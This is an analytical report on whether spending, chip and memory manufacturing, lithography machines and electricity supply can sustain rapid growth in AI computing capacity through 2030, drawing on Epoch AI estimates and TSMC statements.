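In 2024, most of the growth in computing capacity came from buyers tripling their spending on largely the same chips. In 2025, better chips contributed more than extra spending, because Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over from the H100. Price-performance had barely changed from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year. Another jump should come with Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, but the company had recorded no Rubin sales by July 2026. Epoch AI sees some sign that capacity growth has slowed further, which it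 suggests may reflect a lull between chip generations, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant.

The table probably overstates the gains in 2025. Epoch AI's price-performance study rates a chip by multiplying its peak speed by the number of bits in each operation, which seems to credit Nvidia's GB300 for its very fast 4-bit arithmetic. H100-equivalents count only 8-bit operations, and on that basis Epoch AI found that new capacity grew 2.7-fold in 2025. Forecasters using H100-equivalents should therefore assume that price-performance improves 30–45% a year, so that 70% growth in spending yields 2.2 to 2.5 times as much new capacity.

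### How Epoch AI counts the chips

Chip designers rarely disclose how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates sales from revenue. Its *Methodology* starts with Nvidia's quarterly revenue from computing products, which totalled $102 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025. It removes a few per cent for software and cloud services, splits the rest among chip models using comments from earnings calls, and divides each model's share by its estimated price. It then converts the chip counts to H100-equivalents.

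Google's chips require a different method of estimation because Google doesn't sell most of them. It buys them from Broadcom, which handles their production. Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's results, then divides it by a modelled production cost per chip plus Broadcom's profit margin to get the number of chips. For Amazon, Epoch AI relies mainly on Amazon's statement of how many Trainium2 chips it had shipped.

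Price is the least reliable input. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI's data suggests revenue of about $126 billion. That would buy 5 million chips at $25,000 each, or 4.2 million at $30,000, which is closer to Huang's count. For Blackwell, Epoch AI's method gave 2.5 million chips by October 2025, about 15% fewer than the 3 million Huang disclosed.

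Errors of that size have little effect on a growth rate if they stay the same from year to year. But if Nvidia raised its prices by 10% and Epoch AI's estimate didn't account for the increase, the extra revenue would be counted as 10% more chips. The estimate is therefore least reliable when shortages are pushing prices up.

### What fourfold growth would cost

The required growth in spending equals the growth in capacity divided by the growth in price-performance, each expressed as a yearly multiple. For capacity additions to grow fourfold a year, spending would have to grow 2.8-fold a year if price-performance improves by 45% a year, and 3.1-fold if it improves by 30%. Both are slightly above the 2.7-fold rise behind the financing view.

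The next table compares that with two slower paths. It starts from the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, including 13 million sold that year. If 2026 sales are 2.5 times 2025 sales, the total will reach about 53 million by the end of 2026. Each range covers price-performance growth of 30% to 45%.

| Hyperscaler spending after 2026 | Spending in 2030 | World total sold by the end of 2030 |
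|---|---|---|
| Follows analysts' consensus | $1.2 trillion | 450–600 million H100-equivalents |
| Grows 70% a year | $6.5 trillion | 1.4–2.1 billion |
| Grows fast enough for fourfold additions | $45–70 trillion | about 11 billion |

The spending in the last row equals about half of the world's current annual output. The middle row requires more than eight times the 2026 budget. The consensus forecast in Vanguard's chart is that spending will reach $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stay almost flat. Analysts' poor record on 2026 is a reason to doubt that growth will stop so abruptly, particularly as TrendForce has raised its growth forecast for 2027 from 50% to 60%. But sustaining fourfold growth would require nearly forty times the spending in the consensus forecast.

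Even on the consensus path, the world's total computing capacity grows by 70–80% a year from 2026 to 2030. By then it is more than twenty times the 19.3 million H100-equivalents needed for a 150-day training run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP. A run of that size therefore doesn't require fourfold growth in the world's capacity, but one developer would have to obtain a few per cent of the total.

The table counts every chip sold, without subtracting those retired. If chips lasted only three years, a fifth to a quarter of the consensus total would be retired by the end of 2030. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $8.5 billion a year, including that year's share of the capital cost, and that this would rise to $13 billion if the computing equipment lasted three years.

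### When extra money raises prices

The calculation so far has assumed that suppliers deliver whatever buyers pay for. How much more they actually deliver depends on the elasticity of supply, which is the percentage rise in quantity for each 1% rise in price. If the elasticity is 0.5, a 10% rise in price yields about 5% more chips.

Suppose that buyers spend $3 million a year on 100 chips at $30,000 each, then raise their budget by 70% to $5.1 million. The result depends on the elasticity:

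| Supply elasticity | New price | Chips sold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (suppliers can't make more) | $51,000 | 100 |
| 0.5 | $42,700 | 119 |
| 2 | $35,800 | 142 |
| Unlimited | $30,000 | 170 |

If spending grows by a factor of g and the elasticity is e, the quantity grows by a factor of g^(e ÷ (1 + e)). In the first row, buyers spend an extra $2.1 million and get no more chips. If each chip costs $7,500 to make, in line with Nvidia's gross margin of about 75%, the supplier's profit rises from $2.25 million to $4.35 million.

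Buyers can avoid paying part of that margin by designing their own chips. Google's TPU v6e provides about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as the average purchase in late 2025, according to Epoch AI, partly because Google pays close to production cost. But custom chips don't relieve a shortage of factory capacity or memory, because they come from the same factories and use the same kind of memory as Nvidia's.

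Applying an elasticity directly to the conversion would count some price changes twice, because Epoch AI's 45% figure already reflects what buyers paid between 2023 and 2025. Only price rises beyond that trend need an adjustment. If shortages, including the rise in memory prices, left hardware 30% more expensive after a year than the trend implies, price-performance would improve by about 12% (1.45 ÷ 1.3) instead of 45%. New capacity would then grow 1.9-fold instead of 2.5-fold.

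The 2026 figures are not yet enough to tell whether this is happening. Total capex grew 87%, which should have produced 2.4 to 2.7 times as much new capacity, and the measured trend of 2.5 times is within that range. But AI spending probably grew faster than total capex, in which case new capacity should have grown more. If other spending stayed at $150 billion a year, AI spending would have grown 2.4-fold and new capacity should have at least tripled. Higher prices could explain the shortfall, but so could spending on deposits and buildings for later years.

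### Rental prices in 2026

The rental market gives quicker evidence. The H100 is a good test because Nvidia has almost stopped selling it, so higher rents can't bring many more into use. Buyers spent $23 billion on H100s and the closely related H200s in the third quarter of 2024, but only $0.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025. An ageing chip should also get cheaper to rent as better ones arrive.

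After AI chip rents rose 30% early in the year, the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand prices again on 1 October. The price of an H100 rose 17%, from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. The largest increase, 21%, was for the B300, the newest Nvidia chip on the list. This suggests that new supply was not catching up with demand, because prices for the newest chips should then have risen least.

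List prices are higher than what customers pay. In mid-October an index of actual H100 rentals was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Even $2.74 is almost twice the $1.40 an hour that Patel estimates the chip costs its owner. Weekly price changes are also noisy. In late November the implied rental price of a B200 rose 4.7% in a week to $9.52, while that of the faster B300 fell 5.7% to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). It is safer for forecasters to follow one index over many months, since switching between indexes can create a false trend.

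The largest buyers also pay to get capacity sooner. Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. For Colossus 1 alone, that would be $5.70 an hour per H100-equivalent. The true rate is lower because the deal includes part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

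Higher chip rents reduce how much computing a developer's money buys. OpenAI's planned $50 billion for compute in 2026 is about three times what it spent in 2025. If it paid 30% more per hour for everything, it would get only 2.3 times as many chip-hours as in 2025. However, long contracts at older prices protect much of its fleet from the increase. The extra rent goes to cloud companies, not chip makers, so it doesn't by itself reduce the computing capacity that each dollar of capex buys. It also gives cloud companies a reason to order more chips and some of the money to do so.

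### Whether high prices bring more supply

That last effect is the main argument against the pessimistic reading of the rental market. High prices encourage suppliers to expand, and supply elasticity measured over a few months is a poor guide to elasticity over years. If elasticity were 0.5 in the first year and 2 after several, the same 70% rise in spending would eventually buy 42% more chips instead of 19%.

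The record since 2023 supports this reply, because suppliers met most of the new demand with more and better chips. Yearly spending on AI chips rose fivefold in two years, yet Epoch AI estimates that the price of an H100 fell from about $30,000 to $26,000. Some suppliers can still increase deliveries quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom's deliveries of Google's TPUs rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, and their computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents.

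Prepayments and long contracts give suppliers more incentive to expand, because the customer takes on part of the risk that a new factory will be underused. Google has made $924 billion of such commitments. Cloud companies' own customers make similar commitments to them. Amazon's chief executive says that its cloud capacity for 2027 is "largely" sold out, along with "a good chunk" of 2028, according to DCD's *AWS capacity "largely" sold out in 2027, Amazon CEO claims*. The claim excludes EC2, Amazon's general-purpose computing service.

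There are two reasons to expect chip supply to respond less to spending than it did in 2023–2025. By 2025 AI chips used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, so suppliers have little of either left to divert from other products. Stable chip prices can also hide a shortage. Nvidia could have charged more for H100s in 2023 but rationed them instead, so buyers' waits didn't appear in price data.

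Prices and commitments will therefore probably increase supply, but mostly towards the end of the decade. For 2027 and 2028, a forecaster should start by assuming that new capacity grows 2.2- to 2.5-fold a year, lower that estimate if spending grows by less than 70%, and lower it again, towards 1.9-fold, if hardware prices rise.

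## How to test whether chip and memory supply can keep up

New AI computing capacity can grow 2.2- to 2.5-fold a year only if chip and memory factories keep pace with corporate budgets. To check whether they can, a forecaster can divide the supply of each component by the amount needed for one accelerator, which is an AI processor with its memory attached. The component that is enough for the fewest accelerators runs out first.

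### How an accelerator is made

Chip production starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. A factory, called a fab, prints many copies of a processor on the wafer and cuts them apart into dies. Chipmakers name each generation of the manufacturing process in nanometres, and a smaller number means more transistors in the same area. The leading AI chips of 2025 were made with 5- to 3-nanometre processes. Fabs need ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print the finest layers.

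The best-known packaging method is TSMC's CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. It places the processor and its memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes a processor die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before shipment.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Capacity | Announced or projected growth | AI's share |
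|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers (3–5 nm) | TSMC (about 90%), then Samsung and Intel | 3.2–3.5 million wafers for 2025's chips | Nearly 20 TSMC plants under construction | 11–12% in 2025 |
| EUV machines | ASML | About 70 a year | About 100 a year by 2030 | About a quarter (rough estimate) |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 65,000–75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 | 100,000 a month by the end of 2026 | Over 90% in 2025 |
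| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | $35 billion of sales in 2025 | New plants from 2027 | Nearly all by late 2025 |

AI's shares of wafers, packaging and memory cover only Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest AI chip designers. The packaging projection comes from Counterpoint Research's *TSMC Strengthening Foundry 2.0 Leadership Amid Strong AI and Packaging Demand* (2025).

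Packaging capacity has grown fastest, from a small base. TSMC could package about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, and its capacity grew about 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025. It would need to grow about 1.4-fold in 2026 to reach 100,000 a month.

Packages are also getting larger. Manufacturers measure their size in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once, about 858 square millimetres. 张's *台积电法说会* reports that TSMC already produces five-reticle packages and is developing versions of 9 and 14 reticles. By area alone, a round wafer has room for at most 16 packages of five reticles but only 5 of 14. Growth in the number of packaging wafers will therefore overstate growth in the number of accelerators.

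### Which component ran short

Epoch AI found that the four designers used over 90% of packaging and HBM but only about 12% of advanced wafers. Its evidence is indirect because none of the suppliers publishes these quantities. For wafers, Epoch divided TSMC's revenue from each generation by an estimated price. For packaging, it drew a straight line between analysts' year-end capacity estimates. For memory, it used Micron's estimates of the market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. It then calculated how much of each component the designers' chips used, based on sales, die sizes and the share of dies that work.

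In May 2026 Epoch AI published a version broken down by quarter, which shows the main shortage shifting from packaging to memory. Packaging was the main limit from late 2024 to early 2025. As TSMC expanded its packaging capacity, the four designers' share of that capacity fell to 80–85%. Memory supply tightened at the same time, and by the second half of 2025 the four were taking nearly all the world's HBM. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027.

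The easing in packaging didn't last, or it was smaller than the four companies' share suggests. In July 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting customers' growth (LSEG, *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). He welcomed a rival packaging technology, EMIB-T, because it would help TSMC sell more wafers. A fall in the four companies' share doesn't prove that capacity is idle, since other buyers may be using the rest.

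The 12% figure for wafers overstates how much AI companies could grow by outbidding everyone else. It implies eightfold growth, but some of the other 88% goes into the same data centres, because AI servers also need ordinary processors and networking chips. Wei says that AI agents are increasing demand for ordinary processors. High-performance computing, the category that includes all of these chips as well as PC processors, brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, while smartphones brought in 21%. These are shares of revenue rather than wafers, but they suggest that AI companies could displace much less than 88% of production.

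AI's share of the newest capacity is also rising quickly. Nvidia's Rubin chips move to the 3-nanometre process, and the company has secured over 70% of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity by 2027, according to *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, 2ooks' notes on Dylan Patel's interview. A forecaster who applied the 2025 share to 2027 would count many wafers as available that Nvidia had already booked.

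### From wafers and memory stacks to H100-equivalents

Suppose that every accelerator resembles Nvidia's B300, with two large processor dies and eight stacks of HBM, and counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents. Assume also that a logic wafer yields 50 working dies, that a packaging wafer holds 15 accelerators and that a memory stack costs $400. These are round numbers for illustration. Epoch AI's supply estimates for 2025 then give:

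| Component | Supply for 2025's chips | Accelerators it allows | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 3.35 million | 84 million | 209 million |
| Packaging wafers | 600,000 | 9 million | 22.5 million |
| Memory stacks | 79 million ($31.6 billion) | 9.9 million | 24.7 million |

Packaging sets the limit at 9 million accelerators. They would need 360,000 logic wafers, or 11% of the supply, which agrees with Epoch AI's estimate. But the packaging and memory limits are so close that a small change in the assumptions would make memory the tighter one. If memory costs $500 a stack, for example, the same spending buys enough for only 7.9 million accelerators.

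Actual sales in 2025 were about 13 million H100-equivalents, well below the 22.5 million in the table. This was mainly because many of the chips sold were older or slower designs, which provided less computing for the packaging and memory they used. The gap leaves room for growth, and by the third quarter of 2026 Google's chips averaged 2.5 H100-equivalents each, the same as in the example.

The calculation can also start from a growth rate and work back to the supply needed. For sales to grow 2.5-fold in 2026, designers would have to ship 32.5 million H100-equivalents, or 13 million accelerators of this kind. They would need 870,000 packaging wafers, 104 million memory stacks and 520,000 logic wafers. If packaging capacity rises steadily to 100,000 wafers a month by the end of the year, about 970,000 packaging wafers will be available in time. Memory makers would have to ship about a third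 more stacks than in 2025. Growth of 2.5-fold therefore looks just possible.

A second year at that rate is much harder, because sales in 2027 would have to reach 81 million H100-equivalents. With the same accelerator, that would take 260 million memory stacks and 2.2 million packaging wafers, almost twice what a line running at 100,000 wafers a month can process in a year. Designers would have to get about twice as much computing from each package, which Rubin may provide. Most of the growth has to come from faster chips, because no supplier plans to double the number of packages or stacks every year.

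The minimum rule is stricter than reality in one respect, because designers can vary the amount of memory per chip. The H200 has the same computing speed as the H100 but carries 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, and the B300 carries 288 gigabytes, or about 115 per H100-equivalent. In a memory shortage, a designer could put less memory on each chip and make more chips, but those chips would be worse at inference and reinforcement learning, which often have to wait for data from memory.

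### Why memory is so scarce

HBM stacks memory dies eight or twelve high and connects them with thousands of vertical wires. These wires and the wide connection to the processor take up space on each die that could otherwise store data. Stacking also wastes good dies, because one failure can ruin the whole stack. If each of twelve layers has a 99% chance of surviving the process, about 89% of the stacks will work. Micron has said that HBM needs about three times as much wafer area as ordinary memory to store the same amount of data.

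Each wafer that a memory maker switches to HBM therefore removes three times as much ordinary memory as it adds in HBM, and the shortage spreads to phones, PCs and servers. According to StationLM's *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2026), memory costs have raised device prices enough to force some consumers out of the market. Higher prices for ordinary memory also slow the switch to HBM, because a wafer of HBM earns more than a wafer of ordinary memory only if HBM sells for over three times as much per gigabyte.

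Prices have risen sharply since 2025. The 2ooks notes, from spring 2026, put prices of DRAM, the type of memory used in both HBM and ordinary modules, at four to five times their earlier level. Profit margins are high too. In July Wei said he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin, which means the company sells its products for about seven times what they cost to make. TSMC's own margin was 67.7%, so it sells its products for about three times what they cost to make.

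Memory was already the most expensive part of an AI chip before most of this increase. Between early 2024 and late 2025, memory's share of component costs rose from 52% to 63%, while packaging's fell from 19% to 15%, according to Epoch AI. The four designers' spending on components grew from $22 billion to $52 billion over the two years, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion rise.

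For the conversion from dollars to computing, the share of memory in a whole data centre matters more. The 2ooks notes put it at 30% of large technology companies' capital spending. If that is right, and if memory prices have risen fourfold, the same equipment would have cost 77.5% as much at the old prices:

70 + (30 ÷ 4) = 77.5

Memory alone would then have made a data centre 29% more expensive, almost the same as the 30% price rise that would slow the growth of new capacity from 2.5-fold to 1.9-fold. The true effect is probably smaller, because suppliers sell much of their HBM under long contracts and its price moves more slowly than ordinary memory's. Rising memory prices are still the best reason to use the lower growth rate for 2027.

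New plants will probably not bring substantial relief until 2028, and it could come later. In Longport's account of the interview, Patel describes clean rooms, the dust-free halls that hold the machines, as the biggest bottleneck in chipmaking in 2026 and 2027. At the end of 2025, Micron expected the first wafers from its new Idaho plant in mid-2027, SK Hynix was preparing to open its first plant at Yongin the same year, and Samsung planned to start its next line at Pyeongtaek in 2028. Once a new line starts, it needs months to reach full output and more time to qualify its HBM with customers.

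### What TSMC said in October 2026

TSMC supplies both the wafers and most of the packaging, so its plans are the best single guide to chip supply. In July, it raised its planned 2026 spending on capital equipment from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, while analysts had expected $53.6 billion, according to S&P Global (2026). About 70–80% of the money is for advanced processes, and 10–20% is for packaging, testing and related work. Morningstar interpreted the increase as a response to the hyperscalers' higher budgets for 2027.

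On 15 October TSMC kept the budget unchanged but announced more construction. Wei said that the company was expanding at an unprecedented pace. Zhang's article (张) reports nearly 25 projects, although the transcript it includes has nearly 20 factories. The smaller number fits the details better, since TSMC plans 13 advanced chip and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad. The timetable for its newest processes is as follows:

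| Plant or process | Volume production |
|---|---|
| 3 nm, new plant in Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| 3 nm, second plant in Arizona | Third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than planned |
| 3 nm, additional plant in Tainan | First half of 2028 |
| 3 nm, second plant in Japan | 2028 |
| 2 nm, several sites in Taiwan | Under way, with yearly capacity more than doubling in 2027 |
| A14, the generation after 2 nm | 2028 |

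The additional Tainan plant departs from TSMC's usual practice, which is to stop adding capacity for a process once it reaches the original target. The plant is due within 15 to 20 months of the announcement, far sooner than the four to five years Epoch AI allows for a factory built from scratch. TSMC is copying a plant it is already building in the same science park, and may have started work on the copy before the announcement. Suppliers can evidently respond faster when they copy an existing plant than when they open a new site or introduce a new process. Wei puts the time from development to high-volume production of a new process at five to seven years.

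TSMC is also getting more output from its existing plants by converting 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre production and shifting work between its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre lines. These measures work quickly but stop adding output once the older lines are full or converted.

Equipment supply has become a concern. In July TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said the company foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion. In October he described equipment supply as tight, though TSMC had been working with toolmakers well in advance. TSMC's capital spending fell from $15.7 billion in the second quarter to $13.8 billion in the third. Late deliveries or the normal timing of payments could explain the fall.

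TSMC told investors that supply would be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to 박 (2026), *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*. The company had considered the cloud companies' budgets, finances, construction and power supply, and still found more demand than it could meet. It had also sent teams to inspect data centres and power supplies in the United States, and Wei said the results were good.

This is useful evidence because TSMC loses money if its customers can't use what they order. The company also had a reason to sound confident, since Asian chip stocks were falling that day over fears about AI financing. Its commitment to another plant gives its statements some support. But inspections in October 2026 can show only whether customers will have power for chips due soon, and the new plants will supply data centres that nobody has built yet. DIGITIMES's *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心 先進半導體製程產能持續供不應求* (2026)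 reports that TSMC repeated its position on 23 November, amid frequent doubts about AI in the market.

Even this expansion looks small compared with the growth in AI. TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year. Most of the new capacity will now be for advanced processes, so advanced capacity will grow faster. Analysts' average forecast for TSMC's spending in 2027 is $75 billion, while Goldman Sachs forecasts $85 billion and UBS $90 billion. Those figures imply increases of 21% to 45%, but much of that spending won't produce chips until 2028 or later.

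### Why suppliers build less than customers ask for

Wei said in July that each customer gives TSMC an honest forecast, but "all the truth together is not a truth". If three companies each plan to win half the market, their orders add up to 150% of it. TSMC therefore makes its own estimate of demand and builds for that, although Wei admitted that the estimate might be wrong.

Overbuilding is expensive because a fab costs the same whether or not it is busy. Suppose a plant costs $20 billion and its owner writes off the cost over five years, or $4 billion a year. TSMC takes about five years to write off its equipment, judging by an analyst's comment in TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* that tools in use since 2022 would be fully depreciated by 2027. If the plant earns $8 billion a year when full and nothing when empty, the owner needs at least a 50% chance of filling it to break even. To estimate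 that chance, the owner must forecast demand several years ahead when deciding whether to build. Memory makers misjudged demand when they expanded during the pandemic boom in laptops and phones, and by 2023 they were selling at a loss.

Buyers can change this calculation by taking on some of the risk. If a customer contributes a nonrefundable $10 billion, the owner's cost falls to $2 billion a year and the required chance falls to 25%. If the customer instead guarantees to buy half the output, the plant covers its costs even if no one else orders anything. Customers' reported offers to pay for SK Hynix's production lines and lithography machines would act as upfront contributions, while long purchase commitments such as Google's act as guarantees.

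These arrangements give a supplier a reason to build, but they don't increase the amount of equipment available. A memory maker that uses a customer's money to buy an EUV machine may just get it before TSMC does. The guarantee can also fail, because a developer that has promised to buy chips for five years may be unable to pay if AI revenue falls short of expectations.

High profits make the caution harder to explain by risk alone. A company with a gross margin of 66% can afford some idle capacity, and a seller with few rivals gains from scarcity. However, TSMC has not raised prices as memory makers have. *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, ‘It will be a long time’* (Morales, 2026) reports that Wei told shareholders in June that prices would stay stable and that TSMC would be unable to meet demand for a long time. Wei argues that customers could not survive a four- or fivefold price increase. With prices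 stable, high demand mainly lengthens TSMC's queues, so wafer prices are a poor measure of the shortage.

Competition also gives TSMC a reason to expand. Wei said in October that the company had no intention of leaving business to others. Intel has raised its 2026 capital spending from $18 billion to $20 billion and expects to spend significantly more in 2027, according to Bits&Chips. But changing suppliers takes years, because a customer has to design its chip for one company's process and test it there.

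In-house chips save Google and Amazon money and give them their own claim on TSMC's capacity. The two companies also give TSMC better information, because they build their own data centres and know how many chips they can install. Wei said that TSMC's customers were working with it to divide wafers among ordinary processors, Nvidia-style graphics chips and custom designs, which all use the same advanced processes.

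Elon Musk's proposed Terafab goes further, since the customer would build the factory. TSMC was dismissive at first, saying in April that there are no shortcuts in building fabs (Nenni, 2026, *TSMC to Elon Musk*). By October the two sides were discussing whether TSMC could use capacity at Terafab. Wei said that various forms of cooperation were possible but that TSMC would have to operate the plant, and Musk is reportedly open to that. TSMC is also considering Texas for its own expansion.

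Such a deal would combine Musk's willingness to take the financial risk with TSMC's experience, which would take a newcomer many years to acquire. The project would still depend on the same lithography machines, and TSMC would have to find engineers for it while building nearly 20 other plants. Because there is no agreement and no production date, a forecast to 2030 should give Terafab little weight.

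### Lithography and the ceiling in 2030

In the March 2026 interview, Patel argued that ASML would be the main constraint on AI computing by 2030 and that power in the United States would not be a problem. The 2ooks notes list the constraints in order: packaging in 2023, power and data centres in 2024 and 2025, logic wafers and memory from 2026, and lithography machines from 2028 to 2030. Chips come last because their supply chain takes longest to expand, and because buyers can get generating equipment from more than a dozen kinds of supplier but EUV machines from only one supplier.

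Patel's ceiling for 2030 comes from a simple division. Producing a gigawatt of AI chips each year occupies about 3.5 EUV machines, and about 700 should be in service by then:

700 ÷ 3.5 = 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year

Phones, PCs and ordinary memory also need EUV machines, so AI chip supply depends on what share of the machines AI could take. If ASML's output rises steadily from 70 machines in 2026 to 100 in 2030, the number in service will double from about 345 at the end of 2026 to 700 at the end of 2030, or grow 19% a year. The 345 machines could make about 100 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else, so the 20–30 gigawatts made in 2026 used roughly a quarter of their capacity.

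The next table converts gigawatts into computing capacity. It starts from 25 gigawatts in 2026 and uses EPRI's assumption that energy efficiency improves by 33% to 52% a year.

| AI's share of EUV machines in 2030 | AI chips made that year | Yearly growth in new computing capacity, 2026–2030 |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter, as in 2026 | 50 gigawatts | 1.6–1.8× |
| Half | 100 gigawatts | 1.9–2.1× |
| All | 200 gigawatts | 2.2–2.6× |

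On these figures, new capacity can keep growing 2.5-fold a year until 2030 only if almost every EUV lithography machine in the world is used to make AI chips. A half share is more plausible and would support about twofold growth. This limit matters less for the target training run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP, which would need 6 gigawatts of chips. Even the lowest case provides 50 gigawatts of new chips in 2030, about eight times that amount.

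Patel's estimate of the supply of EUV machines may be too low. An analyst on TSMC's July call, four months after Patel's interview, said ASML had just announced that it would expand EUV capacity for 2028. An extra 20 machines a year from 2028 through 2030 would add 60 to the total, enough to make 17 gigawatts of chips a year. Patel's ratio of 3.5 machines per gigawatt may also be too rigid, because it applies to particular chips and will change with new processes. TSMC doesn't plan to adopt ASML's more advanced High-NA machines until 2030, so they will add little before then.

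Events since March have supported most of Patel's ranking. TSMC now reports tight equipment supply, and it found no serious power problem when it inspected American data centres. Packaging is the exception, because it was limiting TSMC's customers again in July 2026, three years after the date Patel gives for it. The constraints overlap more than a list of dates suggests, and a past bottleneck can return when demand doubles.

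### China as a comparison

China is a partial test of how much investment can achieve without the best suppliers. Its government and largest technology companies can pay for data centres, but the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and ASML can't sell EUV machines there. Chinese fabs must make their most advanced chips with older lithography machines, which need more steps for each layer and produce fewer working dies.

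Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has a capacity of about 100,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 7% of the capacity of xAI's Colossus 2, and half the number of chips xAI had at its first Colossus site in March 2025.

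Buyers can stockpile memory before an expected limit takes effect. In December 2024 Samsung shipped about 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers, worth about $1.4 billion, just before new American export controls cut off sales. At eight stacks each, that would be enough for nearly 900,000 accelerators. A stockpile can keep production going for a year or two, but after that Chinese companies need a domestic source of HBM.

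The comparison is imperfect because Chinese companies also spend less on AI than American ones, which explains part of the gap, and because they obtained many Nvidia chips legally before the rules tightened. The controls are also a more severe obstacle than any American buyers face, since they block purchases that an American company could usually speed up by offering more money. But companies in either country would need time to build substitutes for their suppliers. Chinese firms have had strong reasons to replace TSMC, ASML and the HBM makers since 2022, and after four years of effort the country has about a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity.

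## How to test whether power supply can keep up

Three separate limits on electricity supply can delay the use of finished chips. Power plants may not generate enough energy over the year, measured in terawatt-hours (billions of kilowatt-hours). They may lack the capacity to meet demand in the few hours when it is highest. Or the region may have enough energy and capacity but no line or transformer able to serve a particular site by a particular date. Spending eases these limits at different speeds, so a forecaster should test them separately.

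### Energy over the year and capacity at the peak

Annual energy is the easiest test to pass. The target training run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP needs about 6 gigawatts for 150 days:

6 gigawatts × 24 hours × 150 days = 21,600 gigawatt-hours, or 21.6 terawatt-hours

American power plants generate roughly 4,400 terawatt-hours a year, so the run would use about half of 1%.

AI as a whole is a much larger load. It uses a few per cent of American electricity, compared with 12% for air conditioning, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). If recent growth continues, American AI data centres could demand 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade. Running constantly, they would use 876 terawatt-hours a year, a fifth of current American generation. According to S&P Global, EPRI and Epoch AI expected in 2025 that demand would exceed 50 gigawatts by 2030. Anthropic expected that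 year that the American industry would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028.

The United States added generation and storage on this scale in 2025, but much of it was solar panels and batteries, which can't supply a data centre through a long winter night. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the world's AI capacity at about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If 72% of that was in the United States, in line with its share of computing capacity, American AI demand would have to grow by about 16 gigawatts a year to reach 100 gigawatts by the end of 2030. Companies added 53 gigawatts of large-scale generation and storage in the United States in 2025, according to Tech Trenches' *China Built the Grid Under the AI War*.

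Meeting peak demand is therefore a harder test. PJM Interconnection, the largest American grid operator, serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC, including the area of northern Virginia with a huge cluster of data centres. PJM uses auctions to pay power plants to be available in a future year. It credits each plant only with its accredited capacity, which is the output the plant can probably deliver when the grid is under the most strain.

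Power Magazine's *PJM's 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard* gives figures that can be used to estimate how much generating capacity a data centre requires. PJM multiplies forecast peak demand by 0.9401 to find the accredited capacity it needs, so a site drawing 1,000 megawatts at the peak adds 940 megawatts to that requirement. The reference plant PJM uses to set its price cap is credited with about 79% of its full output, so serving the site would take about 1,190 megawatts of such plants (940 ÷ 0.79).

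### How a data centre gets a connection

A developer applies to the local utility, stating how much power it wants and when. The utility's engineers model the grid with the new load added and look for lines and transformers that would overload, including if another line fails. They list the upgrades needed and work out who should pay for them. Once the developer signs an agreement and puts down money, the utility orders equipment, builds a substation and any new lines, and connects the site. New power plants go through a similar process in a separate queue. PJM's latest round has 811 projects totalling about 220 gigawatts.

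Queues form partly because each study depends on the projects ahead of it. If a large data centre drops out, the next applicant may no longer need a new line, and engineers have to redo the study. Applying also costs little compared with a year's delay, so developers often approach several utilities about the same project. Three utilities may then each plan for one gigawatt when only one will supply it. By the end of 2025 ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, had received requests for more than 200 gigawatts, over twice its record demand.

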